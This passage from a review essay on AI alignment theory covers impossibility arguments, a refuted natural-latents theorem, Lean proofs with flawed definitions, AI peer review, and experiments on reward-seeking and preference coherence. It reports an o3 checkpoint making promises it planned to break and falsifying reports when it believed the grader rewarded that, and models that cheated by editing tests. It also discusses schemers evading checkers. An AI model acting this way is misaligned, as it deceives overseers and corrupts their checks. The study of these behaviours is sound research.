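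According to the argument for certainty, any method of control has to detect what the machinery is doing to the world, model it, simulate the consequences, compare them with what is wanted, and correct them. Each step misses something, so some effects on the environment escape control. Some of these effects will happen to help the parts that produce them survive and multiply, and those parts will become more common. Machinery needs very different conditions from people. Making silicon chips requires temperatures above 1,400 °C, for example, while human bodies have to stay fairly close to room temperature. Over time, machinery will therefore reshape the planet to suit itself, whatever goals its designers gave it. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

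This argument applies even if the AI doesn't scheme or have goals, which makes it more interesting than another application of the halting problem. It also explains why safety measures might make matters worse. If people remove every part whose harmful effects they can detect, the harmful parts that remain are the ones they can't detect.

A commenter found the evolutionary perspective valuable but thought that claiming impossibility weakened it. The commenter argued that machines could move elsewhere in the solar system, and that designers might give them goals that resist evolutionary pressures. As an example of such restraint, the commenter noted that Hindus in India have refrained from eating cattle for thousands of years, although eating them would often have been to their advantage. The commenter concluded that the evolutionary arguments were "arguments for practical unsolvability",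 not for logical unsolvability. Remmelt objected that a few thousand years is a short time in evolution, that cows and people need nearly the same environment, and that almost all machines would have to show such restraint. Remmelt also replied that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

The commenter is right that a catastrophe isn't certain, even over unlimited time, just because some effects escape control. If the risk is 0.1% every year, the chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years is about 63%, and it approaches certainty after that. But if the risk starts at 0.1% and halves each year, the total never reaches 0.2%. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how accurately machines copy themselves, how strong the selection is, and how fast methods of control improve. The post contains no formal reasoning about any of these, and says so.

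### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

The arguments so far assume that somebody will build a very capable system, but another group of theorems puts limits on learning itself. The best known are the *no free lunch* theorems, which Brcic and Yampolskiy summarize as showing that all methods of learning from examples perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. The theorems are true, but under that assumption past examples give no information about new ones. Suppose a coin has landed heads ten times in a row. If all sequences of results are equally likely, the next one is as likely to be tails as heads, and no method of prediction beats any other. In a world with regularities, such as one where some coins have two heads, a method that looks for those regularities does better.

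Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a more ambitious proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine a learning method that receives examples of situations and human behaviour and must produce a reasonably short program that behaves as people do. The program only has to do slightly better than chance, and the learning method can be anything, including one nobody has invented yet. They prove that this task is *intractable*, meaning that as the situations become more complex, the time needed grows so fast that no realistic amount of computing power would be enough. A fast method would also solve a class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. They conclude that nobody will create human-like AI by training on data.

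Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He pointed out that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. It requires the learning method to succeed however the examples of behaviour are distributed, even if the distribution would defeat any learner. Suppose, for example, that each situation is a number, and the "right" behaviour is to name the first digit of that number after encryption with a secret key. A short program that contains the key gets every case right, but nobody knows a fast way to find that program from examples. Nothing suggests that human behaviour is complicated in this way.

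Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like", so that it dealt with human behaviour rather than behaviour in general. It would also have to account for any real learning system finding some patterns more easily than others, possibly including the patterns in human behaviour.

This argument has the same fault that CSER found in the argument about containment, which applied a theorem about arbitrary programs to the programs people build. Language models trained on human text already do far better than chance at many things people do. This doesn't refute the theorem about how the difficulty of learning grows with the size of the problem, but it suggests that the cases developers face aren't the hard ones. Guerzhoy's objection doesn't prove that learning human-like intelligence is feasible.

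### Results that come with their limits

Some impossibility results are more useful than others because they identify what would make the task possible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do. A person's behaviour depends on both their preferences and how they act on them. Someone who always picks cake over fruit might prefer cake and choose sensibly, prefer fruit and reliably choose the opposite of what they want, or have no preference and follow a habit. All three explanations fit everything the person will ever do, so more observation doesn't help tell them apart.

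Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity isn't enough to identify the right explanation of a person's choices, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the true one. For example, a person who likes cake and chooses sensibly would pick cake over fruit. Reversing both the preference and the way of choosing gives a person who likes fruit but picks what they like less, which explains the same choice. A machine that acted on the wrong explanation could serve the person's real preferences very badly.

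They conclude that a machine can't learn human preferences from behaviour alone. It also needs assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences, for example that people who look pleased have usually got what they wanted, and it can't derive these assumptions from the behaviour. This rules out one approach but leaves open whether a machine could learn preferences if researchers added such assumptions.

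*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats alignment as a communication problem in which agents, both people and AI systems, must with high probability reach approximate agreement on a set of objectives. Nayebi proves a minimum for how much information they have to exchange. When there are enough agents or enough objectives, that minimum is large, however intelligent the agents are and however much computing power they have. As a rough illustration, if 100 people each sent one bit about each of 1,000 objectives, they would send 100,000 bits, and describing anyone's values takes much more than one bit.

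Nayebi also gives procedures by which the agents can reach agreement, so the result shows both the minimum that alignment requires and that it is achievable within the model. The practical lesson is to agree on fewer objectives instead of trying to encode all human values. But the model may not fit, since people who want a system to obey a shutdown command may not need to agree with it about much else.

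### Three questions to ask

More claims of this kind will appear, partly because the new Alignment Journal has called for impossibility results and refutations. Three questions help readers judge such claims.

*Over which class of systems does the claim hold?* Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated undecidability with the busy beaver puzzle, which is to find how much a simple computing machine of a given size can do before it halts. When they published, nobody knew the answer for machines with five internal states, partly because about 40 of these machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have since found the answer in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They decided whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and checked the whole proof with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The longest-running machine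 that halts takes 47,176,870 steps, the same as the record-holder from 1989.

The puzzle remains undecidable over machines of all sizes, but people have now solved it for five-state machines. Alfonseca and colleagues had explained that this could happen, since each size has an answer and only the complexity of the method has to grow without limit. AI systems are vastly larger, so checking every case is infeasible. But the obstacle to verifying them is then the amount of work required, which developers can reduce by choosing simpler designs.

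*What counts as success?* *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines this unusually clearly. It claims that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI system "infallibly, completely, and tractably". That is, no algorithm can make no mistakes, give a verdict on every system, and do so in a reasonable time. The claim covers both systems with unlimited inputs and the class of all finite computers, so pointing out that real computers have finite memory doesn't refute it. But a developer who is willing to discard any system the algorithm can't certify doesn't need a verdict on every system. The developer would lose some systems that would have been safe, which is a serious loss if they include all the useful ones.

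*Does the worst case matter?* A proof of undecidability needs only one kind of program that defeats the checker. Melo and colleagues describe one that contains a copy of the checker, runs the copy on its own code, and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. CSER notes that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, so ordinary engineers rarely need to worry about one. Yampolskiy replies that in security people should plan for the worst case, which is right whenever something is searching for that case. A scheming AI might search for behaviour that its checker can't predict, so the worst case matters more for AI than for most software.

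If a checker rejects whatever it can't verify, a scheming AI system can't get approved by being hard to verify. It would need a flaw in the checker or a kind of harm missing from the checker's definition.

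## Errors in proofs, and what proof checkers and AI reviewers catch

Most of the faults described so far are in definitions or interpretations, and the proofs are correct. But proofs can also be wrong, even when careful people have read them. In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell published a theorem that two other researchers showed to be false about six weeks later.

### A theorem about shared information

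Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study when two agents that learn about the same world will have concepts that translate into each other. The agents make the same predictions but may explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. For example, the temperature of a room is a latent that explains why two thermometers in it agree. A *natural* latent meets two conditions:

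- *Mediation*: once you know the temperature, one thermometer tells you nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: either thermometer alone tells you as much about the temperature as both together.

Real data meet these conditions only approximately, so the theory needs theorems about how errors grow. One such theorem concerns *resampling*, which means replacing the latent's value with one drawn at random based on just one of the observations. *What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?* illustrates a similar idea with genomes. If you throw one genome away and draw a replacement based on all the others, any sequence they share will survive. Resampling should therefore preserve redundant information. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, the post with the false theorem, claimed that if the latent's redundancy errors are at most ε, the resampled latent's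 errors are at most 9ε.

Wentworth and Lorell measured errors by the *KL divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one. If rain is certain, a forecast of 50% has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.7, and a forecast of 1% has a divergence of about 4.6.

Their proof had three steps:

1. Replace the latent with one that usually shows a meaningless constant. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so a bound that holds for tiny errors holds for all errors.
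2. When errors are tiny, the KL divergence is almost proportional to the square of an ordinary distance.
3. Three steps of length at most √ε lead from one end of the comparison to the other, so the total distance is at most 3√ε. Squaring it gives 9ε.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the second step fails. The approximation requires the ratio of the true probability to the predicted probability to be close to 1 for each outcome, and shrinking both probabilities doesn't necessarily bring their ratio closer to 1. For example, halving 2% and 1% gives 1% and 0.5%, which are closer together but still differ by a factor of two. If the true probability is a million times the predicted one, the KL divergence is more than six times the approximation, however small both probabilities are.

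Gillen and Harwood's counterexamples are complicated, but a simpler one shows the problem. Two sensors on a door both read "open" on half of all days. On one day in 100,000, the first reads "closed" and the second reads "open". On all other days, both read "closed". A light flashes on 1 in 1,000 of the days when the first sensor reads "open", and never on other days. The latent is whether the light flashes. The second sensor predicts the light almost as well as both sensors together, because it misleads only on the one day in 100,000 when they disagree. On that day, its "open" reading implies a small chance of a flash, when in fact there is none.

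Now resample, so that the light depends on the second sensor instead. It can then flash while the first sensor reads "closed", which someone who sees only that sensor would expect on about one "closed" day in 50 million. The KL divergence heavily penalizes such surprises, and the new error is nearly 11 times the old one. If the sensors disagree on only one day in a billion, it is 20 times the old one, and there is no upper limit. (The theorem requires every probability to be above zero, but replacing the zeros with small enough positive numbers barely changes these figures.)

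### How the error survived, and what replaced it

Both pairs of researchers found counterexamples before they believed them. Wentworth and Lorell had searched by computer for the worst case and found a ratio of about 4. They had also come across counterexamples like Gillen and Harwood's but "thought it was just numerical error". Gillen and Harwood found theirs while looking for support for a *tighter* bound. One of them was "totally convinced" that it was a numerical error too, and spent a full day trying to trace it in the code. By then they had worked through the proof and felt confident of every step. They were persuaded when they redid the calculation with symbolic algebra software, which avoids most rounding errors.

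Wentworth and Lorell posted a running log of their checks under the comment. They first thought the gap might be harmless, then accepted the counterexample, and then estimated a more than 80% chance that the gap was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

About two weeks after the refutation, Lorell published a replacement, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average. An outcome's probability under either distribution is at most twice its average probability, so one surprising outcome can no longer dominate the error. The square root of this divergence is also a true distance, so the argument about adding up steps holds exactly. If all the original errors equal ε, the new ones are at most 9ε, the same bound as in the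 false theorem. The new result also covers mediation.

The repair changed what "approximately" means, and proving the new theorem doesn't settle whether the new measure is the right one. Lorell was not sure that it was, and one commenter defended the KL divergence as more principled because it measures how much worse predictions are when they come from the wrong model.

The old theorem had also been used to prove that any natural latent involving some randomness implies a deterministic one that is almost as good, so that result was left without a proof. Wentworth and Lorell proposed a general conjecture that might help to recover it, but Lorell refuted the conjecture numerically. He and Wentworth then proved a narrower version with help from a language model. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* reports that in the cases Harwood and Gillen tested, the best deterministic latent never seemed to have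 more than twice the error of the best random one. They were still looking for a proof.

### What a proof assistant checks

A *proof assistant* is a program, such as Lean, that checks every step of a formally written proof. It would not have accepted the faulty second step, because it would have required a proof that the approximation was valid. But it checks only that the conclusion follows from the definitions as written. Here is a short theorem about shutdown in Lean:

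```
structure System where
  buttonPressed : Bool
  runningCopies : Nat

def isShutDown (s : System) : Prop :=
  s.buttonPressed = true

theorem button_works (s : System)
    (h : s.buttonPressed = true) : isShutDown s := h
```

The first three lines describe an AI system by whether someone has pressed its off button and how many copies of it are running. The definition then counts a system as shut down if someone has pressed the button. The theorem states that pressing the button shuts the system down, and Lean accepts it. The theorem holds even for a system with a thousand copies still running, because the definition doesn't include the number of copies. If the definition required `s.runningCopies = 0` instead, the theorem would be false and Lean would reject the proof, but Lean cannot determine which definition is better.

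A mistake of this kind appeared in *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), which formalizes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from decision theory in Lean and presents it as a foundation for work on AI alignment. The usual continuity axiom concerns three options, each strictly better than the next. Li's version, as printed in May 2025, requires only that the first be strictly better than the last, so the middle option can be the same as the first.

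With that small change, only agents that are indifferent between all options can satisfy the axioms. Suppose an agent prefers Paris to a remote village, as in Li's own example. If Paris is both the best and the middle option, the axiom requires some gamble between Paris and the village to be strictly better than a sure trip to Paris. Independence implies the opposite. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any agent that prefers one option to another, even though every step of the proof can still be valid. Li lists eliminating unnoticed assumptions as an advantage of formal verification, but Lean doesn't check whether anything interesting satisfies the axioms it is given.

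Researchers can guard against this simply by also asking for a formal proof that some ordinary case, such as an agent that prefers Paris to the village, satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Li's axioms would fail that test.

There is little formal work on alignment itself. The best example is Google DeepMind's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, on a proposal to have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge with much less computing power. The theorem shows that, for arguments involving some randomness, the judge will probably reach the right answer under certain conditions. The Lean version proves this but omits the method's memory requirements and counts only some of the computing time. It also changes one definition, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the result "a fairly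 simple theorem" and the paper behind it "just a baby step".

*lunatic at large's shortform*, by a LessWrong user who works on debate, raises the more basic concern that such theorems are about the output of a fixed computation, whereas many real questions have no fixed computation behind them. For example, someone who wants to know whether a submarine will leak at a depth of one kilometre can simulate it in ever finer detail, and has to decide when to stop. The user suggests asking each debater how fine a simulation must be to support their side, then running the finer of the two. The user also notes that Lean's main library of mathematics contained almost no game theory, so even an AI system with perfect reasoning could not have given the user checkable proofs about these questions until someone had written the questions in Lean.

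### When AI writes the proofs

AI systems can now prove theorems far harder than any in this field. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that month, both with versions for the proof checker Lean. The problem is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s.

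For alignment theory, the most direct benefit is that errors like the one about resampling should become rare. A researcher can ask an AI system to prove a theorem in Lean or find a counterexample, and if it can do neither, that is a reason for caution. Informal checks also help a little. One reader had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write code to search for counterexamples to Lorell's replacement theorem, and the search found none. But the reader admitted to not reading the code. A formal proof would cover every case, whereas a search like this could easily have missed the flaw in the first theorem, which shows up only with very lopsided probabilities.

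VP ≠ VNP was also an unusually suitable problem, because specialists had agreed for decades on exactly what it meant. They have no such agreement about "aligned", "shut down" or "seeks power". When proofs are easy to produce, the lack of agreement may be harder to notice, since anyone can try a hundred definitions overnight and publish the one that yields the desired theorem. Conant and Ashby's warning about adjusting the definitions applies more strongly when adjusting them takes so little effort.

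Quinn, a proof engineer, makes a similar point in *speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof*. In Quinn's experience, the gap between the world and the specification does more harm than the gap between the specification and the program. Quinn also argues that a proof you don't understand is only evidence. If an alien sends you a gigabyte of code that appears to prove a famous conjecture, you don't have to believe the result just because you ran the code through the proof assistant Coq.

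This overstates the problem for established mathematics. Even if the proof runs to a gigabyte, a reader only has to follow the statement and the definitions it uses, which are often short. As one commenter noted, the reader needs to check that the file proves the right statement. But for a theorem about AI systems, the definitions may be long and contentious, and reading them is most of the work. Another commenter suggested listing the assumptions behind each approach to alignment and ranking the approaches by how realistic their assumptions are. In response to a similar proposal, Quinn said that "formal methods do not second guess assumptions".

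AI can also help check definitions by looking for strange cases that satisfy them, such as the system with a thousand running copies, and suggesting better ones. But somebody still has to judge whether a strange case counts as a shutdown, and no proof assistant can certify that judgement. Formal proof is also useful for narrower questions. A commenter who works on software for autonomous cars recommended using it on the ordinary code around an AI model, for example to prove that a module doesn't leak memory or that a faster version of a function gives the same results as the original.

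### AI reviewers

A proof assistant needs a formal proof, but an AI reviewer can read an ordinary paper, including its interpretation. The largest test so far was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, where all 22,977 papers that went to full review received an AI review for under $1 each. The Alignment Journal summarizes the organizers' report, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in finding technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors than human ones, and their most common complaint was weak judgement about a paper's novelty and significance. Only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

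These are opinions, and measured error rates are harder to find:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| AI error-checker on AI conference papers | 83% of the mistakes it reported were real; it found 60% of deliberately planted errors |
| AAAI-26 system on 783 altered versions of 120 accepted papers | Found a share of the planted errors 21 percentage points higher than a single prompt did |
| Automated reviewer predicting decisions to accept or reject | 69% balanced accuracy, against 66% for human reviewers |

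The first result comes from Scalene, a newsletter on peer review. Of every 100 reports the tool makes, 17 are false alarms, and it misses 40 of every 100 planted errors. Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, because their authors have already missed them. The third result comes from *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so guessing would score 50%. The score measures agreement with conference decisions, which can be wrong. The AI reviewer in that paper used o4-mini, which newer models have long since surpassed.

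*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) warns against confusing two uses of AI review. Checking for fake citations or irreproducible results is reasonable, because a sound paper should pass. Using machine-detectable signals to judge a paper's scientific value is much less justified. The 2019 power-seeking theorem would have passed the first kind of check, since the fault Shah and Kosoy found was in Turner's interpretation of it.

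The Alignment Journal's plans are mostly consistent with this distinction. It wants AI to flag problems that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two, including mathematical mistakes and unreliable inferences. If the flags prove accurate, the journal may return flagged papers automatically, and authors could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems. The journal also plans to buy reports from a specialized service such as Refine, which it estimates would cost $30 to $50 a paper. Reviewers would see these reports only after submitting their own, so that the AI doesn't influence their first impressions. The journal knows of no independent, systematic comparison of these services with one another or with human reviewers.

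LLMs conduct and write all the research in *Mirror*, the Machine Institute's journal about the inner workings of LLMs. The institute's description of the journal, as quoted on the Living Library's *Mirror* page, doesn't include an error rate. The institute hopes that future AI systems for safety research will train on the journal's papers. If they do, an undetected mistake could affect later research even if no person reads the paper that contains it.

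## Testing the predictions on trained models

Experiments on trained models can now test some claims that neither a proof assistant nor a reviewer can settle. This section covers the claims that reward training produces systems that want reward, that capable systems have coherent preferences, and that AI systems will resist shutdown.

### Does training on reward produce a desire for reward?

Many arguments about AI risk assume that a system trained with rewards will pursue reward. In 2022 Turner argued that this is generally false. He called an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward.

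His argument is about how training works. Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button each time it succeeds. The algorithm strengthens whatever was happening in the robot's network just before the reward. The network was probably processing the rubbish and the bin, so the robot gets better at recognizing rubbish and more inclined to pick it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious motive to seize the button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead of picking up rubbish.

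In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the argument to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which make high-scoring actions more likely without learning a model of the environment. Some other methods can lead to reward maximization under the right conditions. Value iteration, for example, estimates how much reward can follow from each state. It passes the value of a distant reward back one state at a time until the policy leads to that reward. Turner argued that the conditions don't hold in the real world, where a system that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

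Training selects for high reward, but it doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, and people mostly want other things. Turner also pointed out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects will score as well as one that seeks reward. Experiments can show which of these agents training tends to produce. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features were an important influence on the agents' behaviour.

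One commenter thought the answer also depends on what training selects. If it selects whole policies, it favors whichever policy earns the most reward, however it does so. If it strengthens parts of a policy, a system could protect its values by earning reward only for things it already valued, even if it earned less reward overall.

Language models raise a more serious problem for Turner's argument. He had asked why a robot would think about reward early in training, any more than about the colour of the walls. But a language model is trained on a lot of text about rewards and grading before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may reason about them from the start. Training will then strengthen that reasoning whenever it leads to a high score. In 2025 Turner conceded that he hadn't understood this, and wrote that the question "still comes down to empirics".

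### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that tries to score well behaves like one that tries to do what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

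The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four *checkpoints*, or saved copies, from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader and another authority want opposite things. For example, in one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. In another copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

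Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognize that as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one case, and wrote its code in the users' style as a result. The documents also had to describe two authorities. In a pilot with only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

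Højmark and colleagues used three choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. This took 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to favour the grader over each of the other three authorities rose during the run, while their preferences among those three changed much less. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

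A loop harms nobody, so the team also tested honesty. In one coding task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded task completion while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other version these were swapped. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

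| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. The 9% is especially informative because a model trying only to finish its coding task would have broken the promise whatever it believed about the grader's view of honesty. In one of the late checkpoint's runs, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the model noted that the leadership considered broken promises unacceptable. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests that an unfinished task would fail, and made the promise while planning to break it. The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive to the belief about the grader than the early one in a second task,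 where success required falsifying a report.

If the gap in behavior between the two copies had not grown across the stages, the experiment would not have supported the idea that reinforcement learning makes models more attentive to their graders, but it would not have been strong evidence against the idea either. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training method extensively before they got reliable results, and they warn that finding no effect on a new model might only mean that the method needs more work.

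The researchers checked that the method can detect preferences they already knew about. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority for the grader and leadership versions. The version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four main sets of tasks, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. When the grader's preference changed, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted its use of comprehensions by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version shifted by 86. The original version of the second model, Kimi K2.5, shifted by 2 points and its cheating version by 15.

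The main result comes from a single training run, and the first attempt to reproduce it on another model found no such effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The post concludes that the training did not make Olmo a reward seeker, but the warning about null results applies. The documents may instead have changed Olmo's behaviour too little to reveal reward seeking.

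The o3 result also doesn't quite contradict Turner, because Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" more broadly. They apply it to any model that acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, including one that wants approval only to protect some other goal, so a schemer would count as a reward-seeker during training. Turner claimed that systems won't primarily value reward for its own sake, and this method can't test that claim. The result does undermine the more reassuring view that training leaves models indifferent to how their work is scored. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several related motives that training favours about equally, so ruling it out would still leave the others.

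### When does training favour reward-seeking?

Measuring one run doesn't explain why the tendency rose. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and published on 3 December 2026, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework describes the pressures in training that make a trait, such as reward-seeking, more or less common. The team tested it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. One prediction is that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

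Suppose a model succeeds 1,200 times in training, half of them by a habit specific to the task and half by working out what the grader wants. With only one task, training strengthens each habit 600 times. If the successes are spread evenly across twelve tasks, each with its own habit, training strengthens each specific habit only 50 times, but it still strengthens the habit of working out what the grader wants 600 times.

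*Physics of RL* describes a toy model with the same tendency. Reasoning about reward comes to dominate if the training is varied enough, even if such reasoning is very rare at the start. The rarer it is, the more variety this takes, and the threshold is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. For instance, if reasoning that is 100 times rarer needs ten times as many kinds of task, reasoning that is 10,000 times rarer needs about a hundred times as many.

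This prediction is easier to refute than Turner's claim. Researchers can train copies of one model with the same amount of computing power, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and measure how strongly each copy favors its grader. The prediction would be wrong if training on more kinds of task made no difference or weakened that tendency. Such experiments would also provide evidence about how strongly training favors one motive over another, which the counting argument for scheming lacks.

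### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Thornley and his critics argued about which preferences a capable agent must have, while Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the preferences of existing language models in *Utility Engineering*. They drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The team asked about each pair several times and in both orders, then calculated the utilities that best fitted the answers.

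The larger models gave more coherent answers. In sets of three outcomes, the largest had circular preferences less than 1% of the time. Random answers would be circular 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. With size, the fitted utilities also predicted choices not used in the fitting more accurately, and the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the expected utility rule requires. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum a model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

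The results would have counted against the claim that more capable models are more coherent if circular preferences had stayed near 25% as models grew, or if the fitted utilities had failed to predict new choices. That possibility makes the finding more meaningful than Shah's construction, in which someone writes a utility function after the fact to fit whatever an agent did.

But the finding doesn't support the usual explanation for coherence, which is that incoherent agents suffer sure losses. The models in this experiment lost nothing by being inconsistent. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities resemble one another, and suspect this is because the models learn from much of the same text. That text might also explain the consistent rankings.

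The experiment also does not settle the dispute about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat confident choices as a sign of complete preferences, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap. If it chooses each option half the time, the method assigns them equal utility. Thornley's test, which adds a dollar to one of the options, could distinguish indifference from a gap.

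Critics also doubt that such answers are stable enough to reveal values. In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported that models' answers to surveys about cultural values changed with the format of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues deal with the effect of option order by asking each question with the options in both orders and combining the answers, but this can hide instability. For example, a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all 500 outcomes.

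The most striking result in "Utility Engineering" is especially hard to interpret. The paper calculates that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly. The figure comes from a fitted curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. Suppose a model hardly reacts to numbers and chooses to save ten people over one only 56% of the time. If it also chooses a Japanese life over an American one 56% of the time, the method gives an exchange rate of ten to one. A model with strong preferences about both could produce the same rate. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know how often the model made each choice, which the exchange rate doesn't show.

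### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that larger and more capable models are often less coherent. They were testing the idea that more intelligent systems are more of a "hot mess", meaning that their behaviour serves no single goal. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts:

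error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the part that repeats from one attempt to the next, and *variance* is the part that changes. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 12 every time has an average squared error of 4, all of it bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it is variance. The measure of incoherence is the share of the error that is variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. (For multiple-choice questions, the study mostly uses a version based on the KL divergence.)

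The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually taking at least 30 samples for each question. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, but this doesn't fully explain the pattern. When the team split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, both were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more incoherent.

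The effect of model size was mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards a function's lowest point. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

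Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes less erratic overall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, while a large one has 2 and 6. The large model has less of both kinds of error, but its incoherence (the share of error due to variance) is 75%, compared with 25% for the small one.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Evidence that longer reasoning made errors more consistent would have counted against their view. But their "hot mess" study reveals little about models that have learned a wrong goal, because its tasks had clear right answers, which they believe the models' training had aimed at. They say that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias might come to dominate as models improve. This is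 the situation in the promise-breaking experiment, where the late checkpoint broke its word in 87% of runs when it believed the grader would reward that.

Hägele and colleagues also argue that we shouldn't expect AI to become an optimizer without considerable effort, because systems that optimize a fixed goal are "measure zero in the space of all dynamical systems". This reassuring counting argument has the same weakness as the one for scheming, which is that it doesn't show what training will select. AI developers also put considerable effort into making models pursue goals effectively.

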